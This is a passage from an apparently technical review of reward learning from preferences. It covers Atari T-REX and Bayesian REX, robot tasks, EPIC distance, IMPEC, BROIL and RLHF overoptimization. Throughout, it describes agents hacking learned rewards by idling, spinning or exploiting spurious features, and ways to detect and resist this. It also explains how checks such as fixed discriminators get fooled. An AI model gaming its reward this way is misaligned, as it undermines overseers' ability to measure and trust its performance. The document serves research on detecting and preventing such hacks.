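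A more important limitation is that the researchers tested each repaired reward on the policies whose games they had just added. The new sample of rewards had to fit those games, so the improvement is weak evidence that the repair prevents other hacks. A better test would add the no-op game and then evaluate a different way of stalling, such as a submarine that moves back and forth without firing. Also, the repair can only reweight the existing features, so if two behaviours have the same summed features, no further ranking can separate them until someone retrains the features.

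### Ensembles and dropout

Bayesian REX varies only the last layer of weights, so every sampled reward uses the same features. An ensemble can vary more than the last layer. The researchers trained five T-REX networks with different starting weights and different snippets from the same demonstrations. They also tried Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout), which trains one network while randomly switching off half of its last-layer weights. Repeating the random switching 50 times after training gives 50 slightly different rewards.

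The table gives the mean predictions for the best saved copy and the no-op policy. For the ensemble, the researchers subtracted each network's average prediction for copy A, so A's mean is always 0.

| Game | Ensemble, D | Ensemble, no-op | Dropout, D | Dropout, no-op |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 282.0 | −1,000.0 | 63.5 | 171.2 |
| Breakout | −57.9 | −39,338.4 | 56.0 | 6,050.7 |
| Enduro | 1,081.1 | −1,618.1 | 663.3 | 1,084.1 |
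| Seaquest | −386.3 | −19,817.9 | 279.6 | 16,211.1 |
| Space Invaders | 443.3 | −211.9 | 28.9 | 8.4 |

Unlike Bayesian REX's mean, the ensemble's mean ranked the no-op policy last in all five games. But in Breakout and Seaquest, the ensemble's mean also ranked A, the weakest of the saved copies, above B, C and D. In Breakout, A scored 2 points and had a mean of 0, while the agent that scored 401 points had a mean of −3,168.5.

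The same fault probably explains both the correct verdict and the errors. In Breakout, compared with A's game, predicted return fell by 0.37 per extra step for the agent that scored 401, 0.40 for an agent that scored 389, and 0.39 for the no-op policy. The ensemble hardly distinguished excellent play from idling, and the no-op policy came last because its game was the longest. Training on equal-length snippets does not determine each network's zero point, and here the average reward per step happened to be negative. If it had been positive, the no-op policy would have come first. In Seaquest, predicted return fell by 0.20 per extra step for the no-op policy, less than for any of the agents that were playing.

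The results in the other three games are more convincing. In Beam Rider, the ensemble's mean rose from A to D, was even higher for two agents that scored over 5,000, and was negative only for the no-op policy. In Enduro and Space Invaders, it also separated idling from playing and ranked the saved copies almost correctly.

The ensemble's bounds were much less useful than its means. In Beam Rider, D's bound was lower than A's (−304.0 against −119.5), and the two agents that scored over 5,000 had bounds below −2,200. In Space Invaders, the no-op policy's bound of −311.9 was higher than those of two agents that scored 928 and 1,144. As with Bayesian REX in Breakout, good play that went beyond the demonstrations looked riskier than doing nothing. The ensemble's bound also includes the spread of returns over individual games, so a policy whose results vary from game to game can have a low bound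 even if the networks score it similarly. Bayesian REX avoids this by averaging the games first.

Dropout did worse on the no-op test. In Breakout and Seaquest, the no-op policy had the highest mean and the highest bound. The Breakout reward mostly measured how long a policy played, because every policy earned between 0.051 and 0.061 per step, whether its game score was 0 or 401. An agent trained on this reward scored 52.6, compared with about 390 for the agents trained with Bayesian REX. In Beam Rider, the no-op policy had a higher mean than D, but it could still be detected by its low bound of −3,385.7. Space Invaders was the only game where the no-op policy ranked last on both the mean and the bound.

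In Enduro, dropout predicted twice as much return for the no-op policy as for A, although the games were equally long. The paper's figures may contain a scaling error here, since dropout also predicted almost exactly twice as much return for an agent that scored 134 as for C, which scored about the same in a game of similar length.

There is also a theoretical objection to dropout. The paper cites earlier work showing that the spread of dropout's predictions does not shrink to zero as data accumulate, so the spread does not necessarily measure how much uncertainty about the reward remains given the demonstrations. A network could be trained on thousands of idle games and its predictions for them could still vary just as much.

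The agent trained on the dropout reward may have scored 0 in Seaquest because it learned to sit still. In the no-op test, that reward predicted 16,211 for doing nothing and no more than 426 for any other policy. The ensemble's agent also scored 0, which is harder to explain because the ensemble's mean for doing nothing was very low. But if training passed the networks' outputs through T-REX's sigmoid, every idle step would have earned a positive reward. A reward can therefore pass a test on its raw output and fail once the training code transforms it, so it makes sense to test the exact number that the agent will receive.

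### Hacks that nobody thinks to test

A low score for an idle policy rules out only one hack. In Beam Rider, the reward passed the no-op test with a bound of −1,557 and ranked all four acted recordings correctly. Yet the left-right hack from the early version had a positive bound under the final version, 10.2 over 2,000 steps. At that rate, its bound would pass D's after about 6,200 steps. Both policies survive for a very long time without scoring, but the sampled rewards differed enough to produce a negative bound only for the idle one.

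The researchers knew to test that movement because an agent had already learned it. Tests are therefore more useful if they include behaviour from past training runs as well as behaviour that people invent. Including recordings of equal length also helps, since they can reveal a fault such as Seaquest's that has little to do with survival time.

The Bayesian REX paper acknowledges that the bound is valid only if the features are good, the random walk has explored the posterior properly and the ranking is accurate. More tests would not remove these assumptions. Brown calls recognizing inadequate features a challenging problem with very few proposed solutions. If none of the 64 features distinguishes a hack from good play, every sampled reward will rate the two alike, and the bound will not reveal the hack.

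A program can also search for the hacks. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) does this for reward models that score text, by training a language model to produce responses that exploit them. It uses a second reward model to help detect responses unlike the first one's training data. For Atari, one could similarly train an agent to find play that scores high under one reward and low under another, and then have a person watch it. Such a search could have found the left-right movement without anyone thinking of it first. But it would miss any hack that scores high under both rewards, and idling in Seaquest scored high under nearly all of the sampled rewards.

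## Controlled experiments where the true reward is known

Tien and colleagues used simulated tasks whose state is a list of named quantities, such as joint angles and distances, so they could see which inputs a reward network relied on. In the Atari runs, nobody could tell which feature of the screen an agent had exploited.

### Three robot tasks with high held-out accuracy

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on the patient's arm. For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded it with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. A program labelled every pair of recordings by comparing their true returns. The largest dataset had 324 recordings, which make 52,326 pairs. Another 60 recordings supplied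 1,770 pairs for testing.

They then fitted a small network to the labels with the Bradley-Terry model and trained a policy for one million steps, using the network's output as the reward. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Policy trained on | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
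| Reacher | | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| Feeding | | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| Itch Scratching | | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

All three learned rewards fail the two-policy test because the policy trained on each one scores higher on it than the policy trained on the true reward does.

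The recordings here included the expert acting without any noise, and an agent that simply copied the best recordings would have done well. A lack of good examples therefore can't explain a bad result, though it could in T-REX, where the demonstrations were all fairly poor.

### How a small correlation becomes a hack

In the Reacher recordings, the arm's rotation speed correlated slightly with the true reward, and the network gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose a learned reward subtracts 1 for each centimetre between the hand and the target and adds 0.1 for each unit of speed. If distances in the recordings range from 0 to 10 and speeds from 0 to 5, speed changes the reward by at most 0.5 per step and rarely decides which of two recordings gets the higher reward. But an arm spinning at 200 gets 20 per step from speed, which is more than it can lose by being far from the target.

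The real network also mistakenly rewarded a larger gap between hand and target along one axis, and it rewarded force at one joint, although the true reward penalizes force. It still correctly ranked a recording in which the arm only folded up below one in which the arm reached the target. But it gave its highest score to an arm that folded up and then spun faster than the noisy expert ever had.

Feeding went wrong for a different reason. The network's inputs include the signed distance from the spoon to the mouth along each axis. Suppose one of these distances, d, is negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward falls with the absolute distance, so it contains a term like −|d|. While the spoon stays in front, −|d| equals d, so a reward term equal to d fits the recordings perfectly. At d = 5, behind the mouth, the true term is −5 but the learned one is +5. Most of the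 low-reward states in the recordings had negative values of d, and the saliency map shows that the network rewarded an increase in d almost everywhere. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

The Itch Scratching network made the same mistake with a signed distance. It also gave too much weight to the movement of two joints, so the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

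### Removing, hiding and combining features

Eight of the 13 numbers in Reacher's state, including the joint angles and speeds, don't affect the true reward. Tien and colleagues call such inputs distractors. Removing all of them greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly as more were left in. Removing the distractors didn't help in Feeding, because the misleading input was the signed distance, which the true reward does depend on. Removing inputs or masking parts of a screen can't correct a network that uses a relevant input incorrectly.

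Hiding a relevant input from the reward network can make the resulting policy fail. When the Feeding reward network had no information about what happened to the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted inputs succeeded 99% of the time. A reward network may therefore need more information than the policy it trains, because a robot can carry a spoon level without tracking the food, but the reward has to measure whether the person was fed.

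With the food visible, the success rate in this comparison was 97%, compared with 60% in the main table. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A larger reward network could explain it, since Feeding with the largest dataset was the only case where performance rose steadily with network size. If so, the main Feeding result depends partly on the chosen network size and is weaker evidence than the results for the other two tasks.

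In the Itch Scratching task, the policy still failed after the researchers added data, enlarged the network, removed the distractors and used error-free labels with all the relevant inputs visible. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network received the quantities needed to work this out but did not learn to combine them. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input that indicates whether a scratch has just occurred. This helps diagnose the failure but is less useful as a remedy, because a designer who can compute that input has already written much of the reward by hand.

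### Labels with errors, and labels with gaps

The labels so far were always correct. The researchers also simulated four kinds of imperfect judge:

- One chooses at random with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close calls.
- One gives less weight to the early part of each recording.
- One skips pairs in which both recordings are poor.
- One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

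Imperfect labels made the policies much worse, even though test accuracy stayed high. With the random judge and the judge that skipped poor pairs, it was at least as high as with perfect labels. One learned reward with 99.5% validation accuracy matched the true reward less closely than another that was trained on less data and had 98.5% validation accuracy.

The judge that skips pairs of bad recordings gives no wrong answers, but the comparisons it leaves out would show the network which kinds of failure are worse than others. An agent in training needs that information to get from bad behaviour to good.

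The random judge's result is also surprising because its errors follow the exact formula under which unlimited comparisons would identify the reward, according to a theorem by Skalse and colleagues. With a finite set of recordings, the roughly 3% of labels that it got wrong did harm, and collecting more of its labels appeared to make the policy worse.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

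Tien and colleagues measured the error in a learned reward directly with EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance, which Gleave and colleagues introduced to compare two reward functions without training a policy on either.

Comparing raw rewards would be misleading, because two rewards can look different and still favour the same behaviour. Suppose one reward pays only for reaching a goal, and another also adds 1 for each step towards it and subtracts 1 for each step away. Walking back and forth gains nothing under either, so if later steps count in full, the best route is the same. This kind of addition, called potential shaping, has the general form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number to each state. EPIC first converts each reward into a standard form in which any such addition cancels out. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a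 chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, √0.5 (about 0.707) for uncorrelated ones, and 1 for opposite ones. The next table gives the distances between learned rewards and the true reward, both on the kind of data used to fit the learned rewards and on the steps that agents took while training on them. The correlations in brackets follow from the formula.

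| Learned reward | Distance on reward-training data | Distance on policy-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 (0.89) | 0.598 (0.28) |
| Larger network | 0.210 (0.91) | 0.707 (0.00) |
| Perfect labels | 0.165 (0.95) | 0.130 (0.97) |
| Labels from the random judge | 0.136 (0.96) | 0.164 (0.95) |
| All relevant inputs visible | 0.165 (0.95) | 0.309 (0.81) |
| Food hidden | 0.684 (0.06) | 0.699 (0.02) |

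Enlarging the network brought its output closer to the true reward on the reward-training data but made it less accurate outside that data. On the steps that agents took, the larger network's output had no correlation with the true reward. In Reacher, enlarging the network at first improved the policy, but further increases made it worse than the policy trained with the smallest network.

The random judge produces a similar reversal, but all four correlations lie between 0.95 and 0.97. Such small differences seem unlikely to explain a large drop in performance. When the food was hidden, there was no reversal, and the EPIC distance was already large on the reward-training data. Measuring it would have revealed that fault before anyone trained a policy, but computing the distance requires knowing the true reward.

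The reversal is consistent with EPIC's guarantee. Gleave and colleagues prove that the true return lost by optimizing the wrong reward is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where ‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the true reward. K is large enough that no transition is more than K times as frequent under either reward's best policy as in the coverage distribution. If an agent spends all its time on a transition that makes up one in 10,000 of the coverage data, K is at least 10,000 and the bound is useless.

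They also built a reward to exploit this weakness. In a maze, their Mirage reward equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote point, where it is higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on data from an expert, 0.017 on data from a random policy, and 0.397 on a mixture of the two, which reached more of the maze. A policy trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for a policy trained on the true reward. A policy trained on a reward learned from preferences in the same maze did well, with a return of −5.6, even though that reward was farther from the true reward than Mirage was on both the expert's data and the random policy's.

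### More data and more varied data

Tien and colleagues repeated their main experiment with three dataset sizes and two more tasks. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft must land gently, and in HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot must run forward. The table shows the average true return of the policy trained on the learned reward.

| Task | 780 pairs | 7,140 pairs | 52,326 pairs | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
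| Reacher | −13.3 | −11.9 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | −153.0 | −45.4 | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | −56.6 | −68.0 | −47.2 | 248.4 |
| Lunar Lander | −5,496 | −6,272 | −747 | 179 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,627 | 2,968 | 1,237 | 3,447 |

More data clearly helped in Feeding, but not enough. In Reacher, test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6% between the smallest and largest datasets, and the success rate from 4% to 10%, but the true return got much worse.

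The two-policy test shows that HalfCheetah's learned reward improved with more data, even though HalfCheetah seems to have done worst with the most data. With 780 pairs, the learned reward was higher for the policy trained on it (1,608) than for the policy trained on the true reward (1,101). With 7,140 pairs, the two policies were almost level. With 52,326 pairs, the learned reward was much higher for the better policy (816 against 191), so the low score of 1,237 came from a failure of reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that this reward was easy to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the network's inputs.

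Even on HalfCheetah, comparisons can teach the wrong reward if they cover too narrow a range of behaviour. McKinney and colleagues learned a reward while an agent trained on it, then froze the reward and trained new agents from scratch. They trained the original agent for one million to eight million steps, using the same number of comparisons each time. Longer training made the original agent run better but the new agents run worse. In a dataset from one of the longest runs, nearly all the clips showed good running. The researchers suspect that the reward contained little information about bad and mediocre movement, which is all that a new agent can do at first. They did not find this trend in their small grid worlds.

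One of those grid worlds has two rooms, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely went outside, so the networks had few comparisons from the outer room and sometimes assigned very high rewards to places there. New agents trained on a single network often did much worse than the original and sometimes earned almost nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original, because the networks didn't all make the same errors.

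### Two repairs that failed

If hacking takes the agent away from the recordings, an obvious response is to penalize it for leaving them. Tien and colleagues had already trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell recorded steps from those of a trained policy. Its output estimates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. In Feeding, this divergence rose from 4.7 to 45.7 when they hid the food. To apply the penalty, they subtracted the estimated divergence from the learned reward, at four strengths.

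None of the penalty strengths helped, and performance got worse. The discriminator was a learned network that stayed fixed during training, so the agent could look for behaviour that it mistook for a recording, just as the agent looked for behaviour that the reward network overrated. The researchers still think that some other form of the penalty might work. The experiment is evidence against a fixed, learned penalty, not against the theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues, which uses the true divergence between two policies. The choice of reference data may also matter, because these recordings include completely random behaviour, so an agent can stay close to them while performing badly.

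The other attempted fix was to keep collecting preferences. After the first round of training, the researchers recorded ten runs by the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the original recordings, and added these comparisons to the dataset. They then briefly retrained both the reward and the policy, and repeated the process 50 times. Test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed badly.

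This seems to contradict Ibarz and colleagues, who found lasting hacks in Atari only when the learned reward was frozen. A shortage of labels can't explain the difference. If the original set had 324 recordings, each round added 10 × 324 + 45 = 3,285 comparisons, so after 16 rounds the new comparisons outnumbered the original 52,326. The Atari agents needed only 6,800 comparisons in total.

The two procedures differ in several other ways, any of which could be responsible. The Atari comparisons used clips of 25 steps, so a low ranking identified a specific moment of bad play, while the robot comparisons covered whole runs. Atari training also had 500 rounds, compared with 50 for the robots, and each round drew clips at random from 100,000 steps of play. Ten runs by one policy, by contrast, may all show the same hack.

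The starting point may matter most, since the robot experiment began with a wrong reward and a policy that had already learned to exploit it, and then adjusted both. In Atari, the reward and the policy developed together, so comparisons could correct a loophole soon after the agent found it. Many of the Atari agents also began by imitating an expert and kept the expert's games in memory throughout training. But Ibarz and colleagues don't report lasting hacks for the agents they trained without demonstrations either.

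The new preferences may also have repaired the robot's reward. The evidence that the reward was still misidentified is low test error combined with poor performance, but the same result would appear if the reward had become correct and the policy was stuck in its earlier behavior. The two-policy test could settle this, as could training a new policy from scratch on the reward from the last round.

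### Spurious cues in a grid world

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces Confusing Minigrid, a benchmark of six small grid worlds. Each was deliberately designed to include features that correlate with success in the training data, whereas such correlations arose by accident in the robot tasks. In three of the worlds, the agent has to walk to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stays there, calm water is a sign of success. A reward for calm water fits those recordings, but an agent can earn it by standing still anywhere. In the other three worlds, the goal is usually in the same place or the object to fetch is usually yellow during training, but this pattern disappears in testing.

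The recordings came from an expert, a nearly random policy and one in between, and at most 10% of them had low returns. The researchers reasoned that real datasets would also contain few serious failures, because failures are expensive. Ordinary preference learning used 300 comparisons of random pairs, or 600 in the two harder worlds. The researchers compared it with their own method, IMPEC (Information-Guided Preference Chain), and with a standard method that picks the pair expected to give the most information about the reward.

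IMPEC uses part of its budget to build a ranking. It picks the recording whose position in the ranking would most reduce uncertainty about the network's weights, then collects enough comparisons to find that position. It infers the remaining comparisons from the ranking, since if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A full ranking of 30 recordings with no ties gives 435 ordered pairs. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the true returns over five runs.

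| Task | Random pairs | Most informative pairs | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 7.3 ± 10.0 | 18.1 ± 2.2 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 5.3 ± 6.8 | 11.8 ± 2.8 |
| Lava | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 13.3 ± 8.4 | 17.7 ± 2.0 |
| Lava, goal position varies | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 3.6 ± 1.5 | 7.2 ± 2.2 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 9.9 ± 2.5 | 11.5 ± 1.2 |
| Go to a door | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 1.7 ± 0.5 |

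The standard deviations for random pairs are large because some runs learned the right reward and others learned the spurious one, depending only on the random seed. In a separate test with 25 runs each, random pairs failed 6 times and IMPEC failed twice. This difference is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.08). Only one of the six differences in the table has a p-value below 0.05.

More data eventually solved the problem in this experiment. Ordinary preference learning still failed in some runs with 900 comparisons, but with 1,500 it was about as consistent as IMPEC. The paper calls this ten times IMPEC's data, but that counts only the 150 random pairs IMPEC started with. IMPEC also used 150 comparisons for sorting, so the saving in human effort is closer to a factor of five.

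Choosing the most informative pairs did no better than choosing at random in most of the worlds. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) 

describes a likely reason, using a toy classification problem with one feature that determines the label and another that merely correlates with it. A model that has learned the correlate is confident even where it is wrong. As *Active Learning of Robust Models* points out, a method that asks only about uncertain cases will then never ask about those.

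### Comparisons that break the correlation

A more direct approach is to test a learned reward on data in which the correlate has changed. Hwang and colleagues did this with their coloured cubes and with a robot that pushes a puck. In the puck task, preferred training runs had a blue floor and the others had a grey one. When the researchers swapped the colours, an ordinary reward learned from comparisons ranked 23% of pairs correctly. A version of ReCouPLe, their method of adding reasons to comparisons, ranked 79% correctly.

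More comparisons of the same kind helped on the task of picking up the larger cube, with numerical states as input. Raising the number from 200 to 2,000 per task increased accuracy after the swap from 57% to 69% without reasons, and from 73% to 91% with them.

Accuracy on changed data may also predict how well a policy will do. In another set of robot tasks, Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between a reward's accuracy on an unseen task and the success of policies trained with that reward, although they compared only four training methods. Accuracy on data similar to the training data is a poorer predictor. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared methods that differed markedly in their accuracy at predicting preferences, but policies trained with their rewards were of similar quality across 12 tasks.

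Recent work on language models tries to remove spurious correlates during training. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) attributes reward hacking to shortcuts in the reward model and adds a regularizer that covers several kinds of shortcut at once. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) trains on ties (pairs that a judge considers equally good), selecting those that most reduce reliance on spurious features.

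The bricks-and-steps example shows why a tie can be informative. Suppose two games both clear 4 bricks, one in 20 steps and the other in 40, and a judge calls them equal. Then 4a + 20b = 4a + 40b, so b, the reward for surviving each step, must be 0. A strict ranking could only limit b to a range. The T-REX loss cannot use ties because it requires one of the two games to be better.

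## Training a policy against an uncertain reward

Extra comparisons rule out some rewards, but several usually still fit the ranking when training begins. With Bayesian REX, researchers trained an agent on a single summary of the sampled rewards and measured the uncertainty only afterwards. Researchers can use a check like this to reject an agent that has hacked the reward, but not to train a better agent. The alternative is to include the disagreement between plausible rewards in the training objective, so that the agent gains little from behaviour that some of them penalize.

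In the bricks-and-steps example, suppose a learner samples three rewards of the form a × bricks + b × steps, and all three rank the demonstrations correctly.

| Game | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 0.5 | a = 0.6, b = −0.1 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best demonstration (6 bricks, 30 steps) | 6 | 21 | 0.6 | 9.2 | 0.6 |
| Doing nothing (0 bricks, 100 steps) | 0 | 50 | −10 | 13.3 | −10 |

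Doing nothing has the higher mean, so an agent that chose between these two games by average reward would stand still. The designer would find on checking afterwards that its return ranges from −10 to 50, and would have to start again. An agent that maximizes the lowest of the three returns would play like the best demonstration.

### BROIL

Maximizing only the lowest return can make an agent useless. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy π that maximizes a weighted sum:

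$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[v(\pi,R)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[v(\pi,R)\big]$$

Here v(π, R) is the policy's return under a sampled reward R. The first term is the mean return over all the samples. The CVaR is the mean return over the worst 1 − α of the samples, so α = 0.95 means the worst 5%. The agent trains on the mean reward when λ = 1 and only on the worst cases when λ = 0.

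The 5th-percentile bound would be a poor substitute for CVaR because it ignores how bad the worst cases are. Suppose a policy earns 10 under 96 of 100 sampled rewards and −1,000 under the other four. Its bound is 10, but its CVaR, the average of the five lowest returns, is −798. Finding the policy with the best bound is also NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. CVaR is easier to work with because it equals

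$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X]=\max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,\sigma-X)\big]\right)$$

The best cutoff σ is roughly the percentile bound. The formula scales up the average shortfall below σ and subtracts it from σ. In the example, σ = 10 gives 10 − 20 × 0.04 × 1,010 = −798.

For problems with finitely many states and known effects for every action, this turns BROIL into a linear program, which a standard solver can handle. In one of the paper's examples, a factory has an ageing machine, and doing nothing is cheapest on average but carries a small risk of a very high cost. With λ = 1, the best policy never replaces any parts. With λ = 0, it always replaces them in the machine's oldest state and sometimes in the two states before it.

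BROIL can also subtract the demonstrations' return under each sampled reward before it computes the mean and the CVaR. Uncertainty about a feature then matters only if the agent encounters that feature more or less often than the demonstrator did. In a small grid world where the demonstrator had avoided the red cells, the agent also avoided them with this baseline and λ = 0. Without the baseline, it took a shortcut through one red cell, because the white cells might also have low rewards.

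### The policy-gradient version

Most robot tasks and video games have too many states for a linear program. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore adapted BROIL to ordinary reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, PG-BROIL, repeats four steps:

1. Play some episodes with the current policy.
2. Calculate the policy's average return v_i under each sampled reward r_i.
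3. Find the cutoff σ* that solves the CVaR formula, by trying each v_i in turn.
4. Adjust the policy to make each action more likely if its weight w_t is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The weight of the action at time t is

$$w_t=\sum_i P(r_i)\,\Phi_t^{r_i}\left(\lambda+\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[v_i\le\sigma^*]\right)$$

where Φ measures how much better the action is, under reward r_i, than what the policy does on average. The indicator **1** is 1 for rewards in the worst fraction and 0 for the rest. With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.95, a reward in the worst 5% gets a factor of 0.8 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8, while any other gets 0.8. The worst reward therefore counts six times as much as each of the others.

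The set of sampled rewards in the worst fraction changes as the policy changes. If the agent starts to earn return merely by surviving, the sampled rewards that penalize survival give it low returns, move into the worst fraction and get more weight in the next update. This correction happens during training and requires no extra episodes, because the same episodes are used to compute returns under every sampled reward.

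### Three tests with ranked demonstrations

Javed and colleagues tested PG-BROIL on three tasks with very few comparisons, using Bayesian REX to sample 20 rewards for each task. In TrashBot, a simulated robot should pick up trash in a white area and stay out of the gray regions around it. The reward is a weighted sum of three yes-or-no features: being in the white area, being in a gray region and picking up trash. A researcher steered the robot by hand to record demonstrations, and the learner received three comparisons. Time in the white area correlated strongly with the preferences but didn't cause them.

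The second task was a version of Reacher with an extra region that might be harmful or beneficial. None of the demonstrations entered this region, so the five comparisons contained no information about it. During training, the region sometimes lay between the arm and its target. The table shows averages per episode for both tasks.

| Trained on | TrashBot: trash collected | TrashBot: steps in gray | Reacher: steps in unknown region | Reacher: steps at target |
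|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrator's actions | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| Single most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Mean of sampled rewards | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

PG-BROIL succeeded more clearly on Reacher. The sampled weights for the unknown region ranged from −1 to 1, but their mean and most likely value both happened to be positive, so agents trained on those rewards often entered the region. PG-BROIL avoided it and still spent about as much time at the target as the agent trained on the mean, although the results varied greatly between episodes.

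In TrashBot, the most likely reward gave a small positive weight to the white area, and the mean reward gave it about as much weight as trash. Many of the sampled rewards gave it a negative weight, so PG-BROIL could not gain much by only staying there. Staying there may not strictly be reward hacking, though. A robot that collects trash inside the white area is rewarded for both, so it would probably pass the two-policy test against one that only stays there. Javed and colleagues suggest that the agent trained on the most likely reward got stuck in a local maximum. If so, PG-BROIL helped by making the white area less of a distraction during training.

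The third task was the Atari game Boxing, with three comparisons and three features: hitting the opponent, being hit and keeping away. PG-BROIL won by 23.9 points on average, while the averages for five other methods ranged from −15.0 to 1.7. The most likely reward and the mean reward both had a high weight on hitting the opponent and did not account for the risk of being hit.

All three tasks used two or three hand-made features that included the true causes of the preferences. An agent learning from pixels may not have features that capture these causes, and the paper leaves that case to future work. The researchers also reported TrashBot and Boxing results for the λ that worked best, which a designer could not identify without the true reward. The choice matters because the best values were far apart. By the formula above, a reward in the worst fraction counted 6 times as much as the others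 in TrashBot and 24 times as much in Boxing. Values of λ near zero sometimes made training unstable. In a navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 had a worse mean and CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2.

### When every sampled reward has the same error

Risk-averse training helps only if some of the sampled rewards penalize the hack. Suppose the learner had sampled three other rewards that also rank the demonstrations correctly.

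| Game | a = 1, b = 0.2 | a = 1, b = 0.3 | a = 1, b = 0.5 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best demonstration | 12 | 15 | 21 | 16 | 12 |
| Doing nothing | 20 | 30 | 50 | 33.3 | 20 |

Doing nothing now has a higher mean return and a higher minimum return than the best demonstration. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement doesn't help much either. With a penalty of one standard deviation, doing nothing still scores about 20.9 and the best demonstration 12.3. All three rewards assign too much value to survival, so any combination of them that stays within their range repeats the error. This happened in Seaquest, where even the 5th-percentile bound for idling was far above any player's.

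Ranking the idle game last would rule out all three rewards, because that ranking requires b to be less than a/45. Risk-averse training produces the safest behaviour under the current set of rewards, but a new comparison can change that set.

### Over-optimization in language models

Language-model developers face the same two problems and have measured them in more detail. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. Developers usually train it with the same Bradley-Terry loss as T-REX, applied to pairs of responses. They then train a language model to score highly under the reward model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

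In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as a policy is optimized against a learned reward model. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, to define the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and used these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

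They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. If every response it gives is 100 times as probable as before, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed these curves:

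$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients α and β here are fitted to the data and are unrelated to CVaR. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, without training the model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n sampling from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

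Both curves rise at first and later fall. For best-of-n, the formula puts the peak at d = α/2β, and the true reward returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to that value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The learned reward keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watched only that number would not notice the decline.

Random errors in the reward model don't explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 above average is then truly better by 1 on average, so the true reward still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond some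 length.

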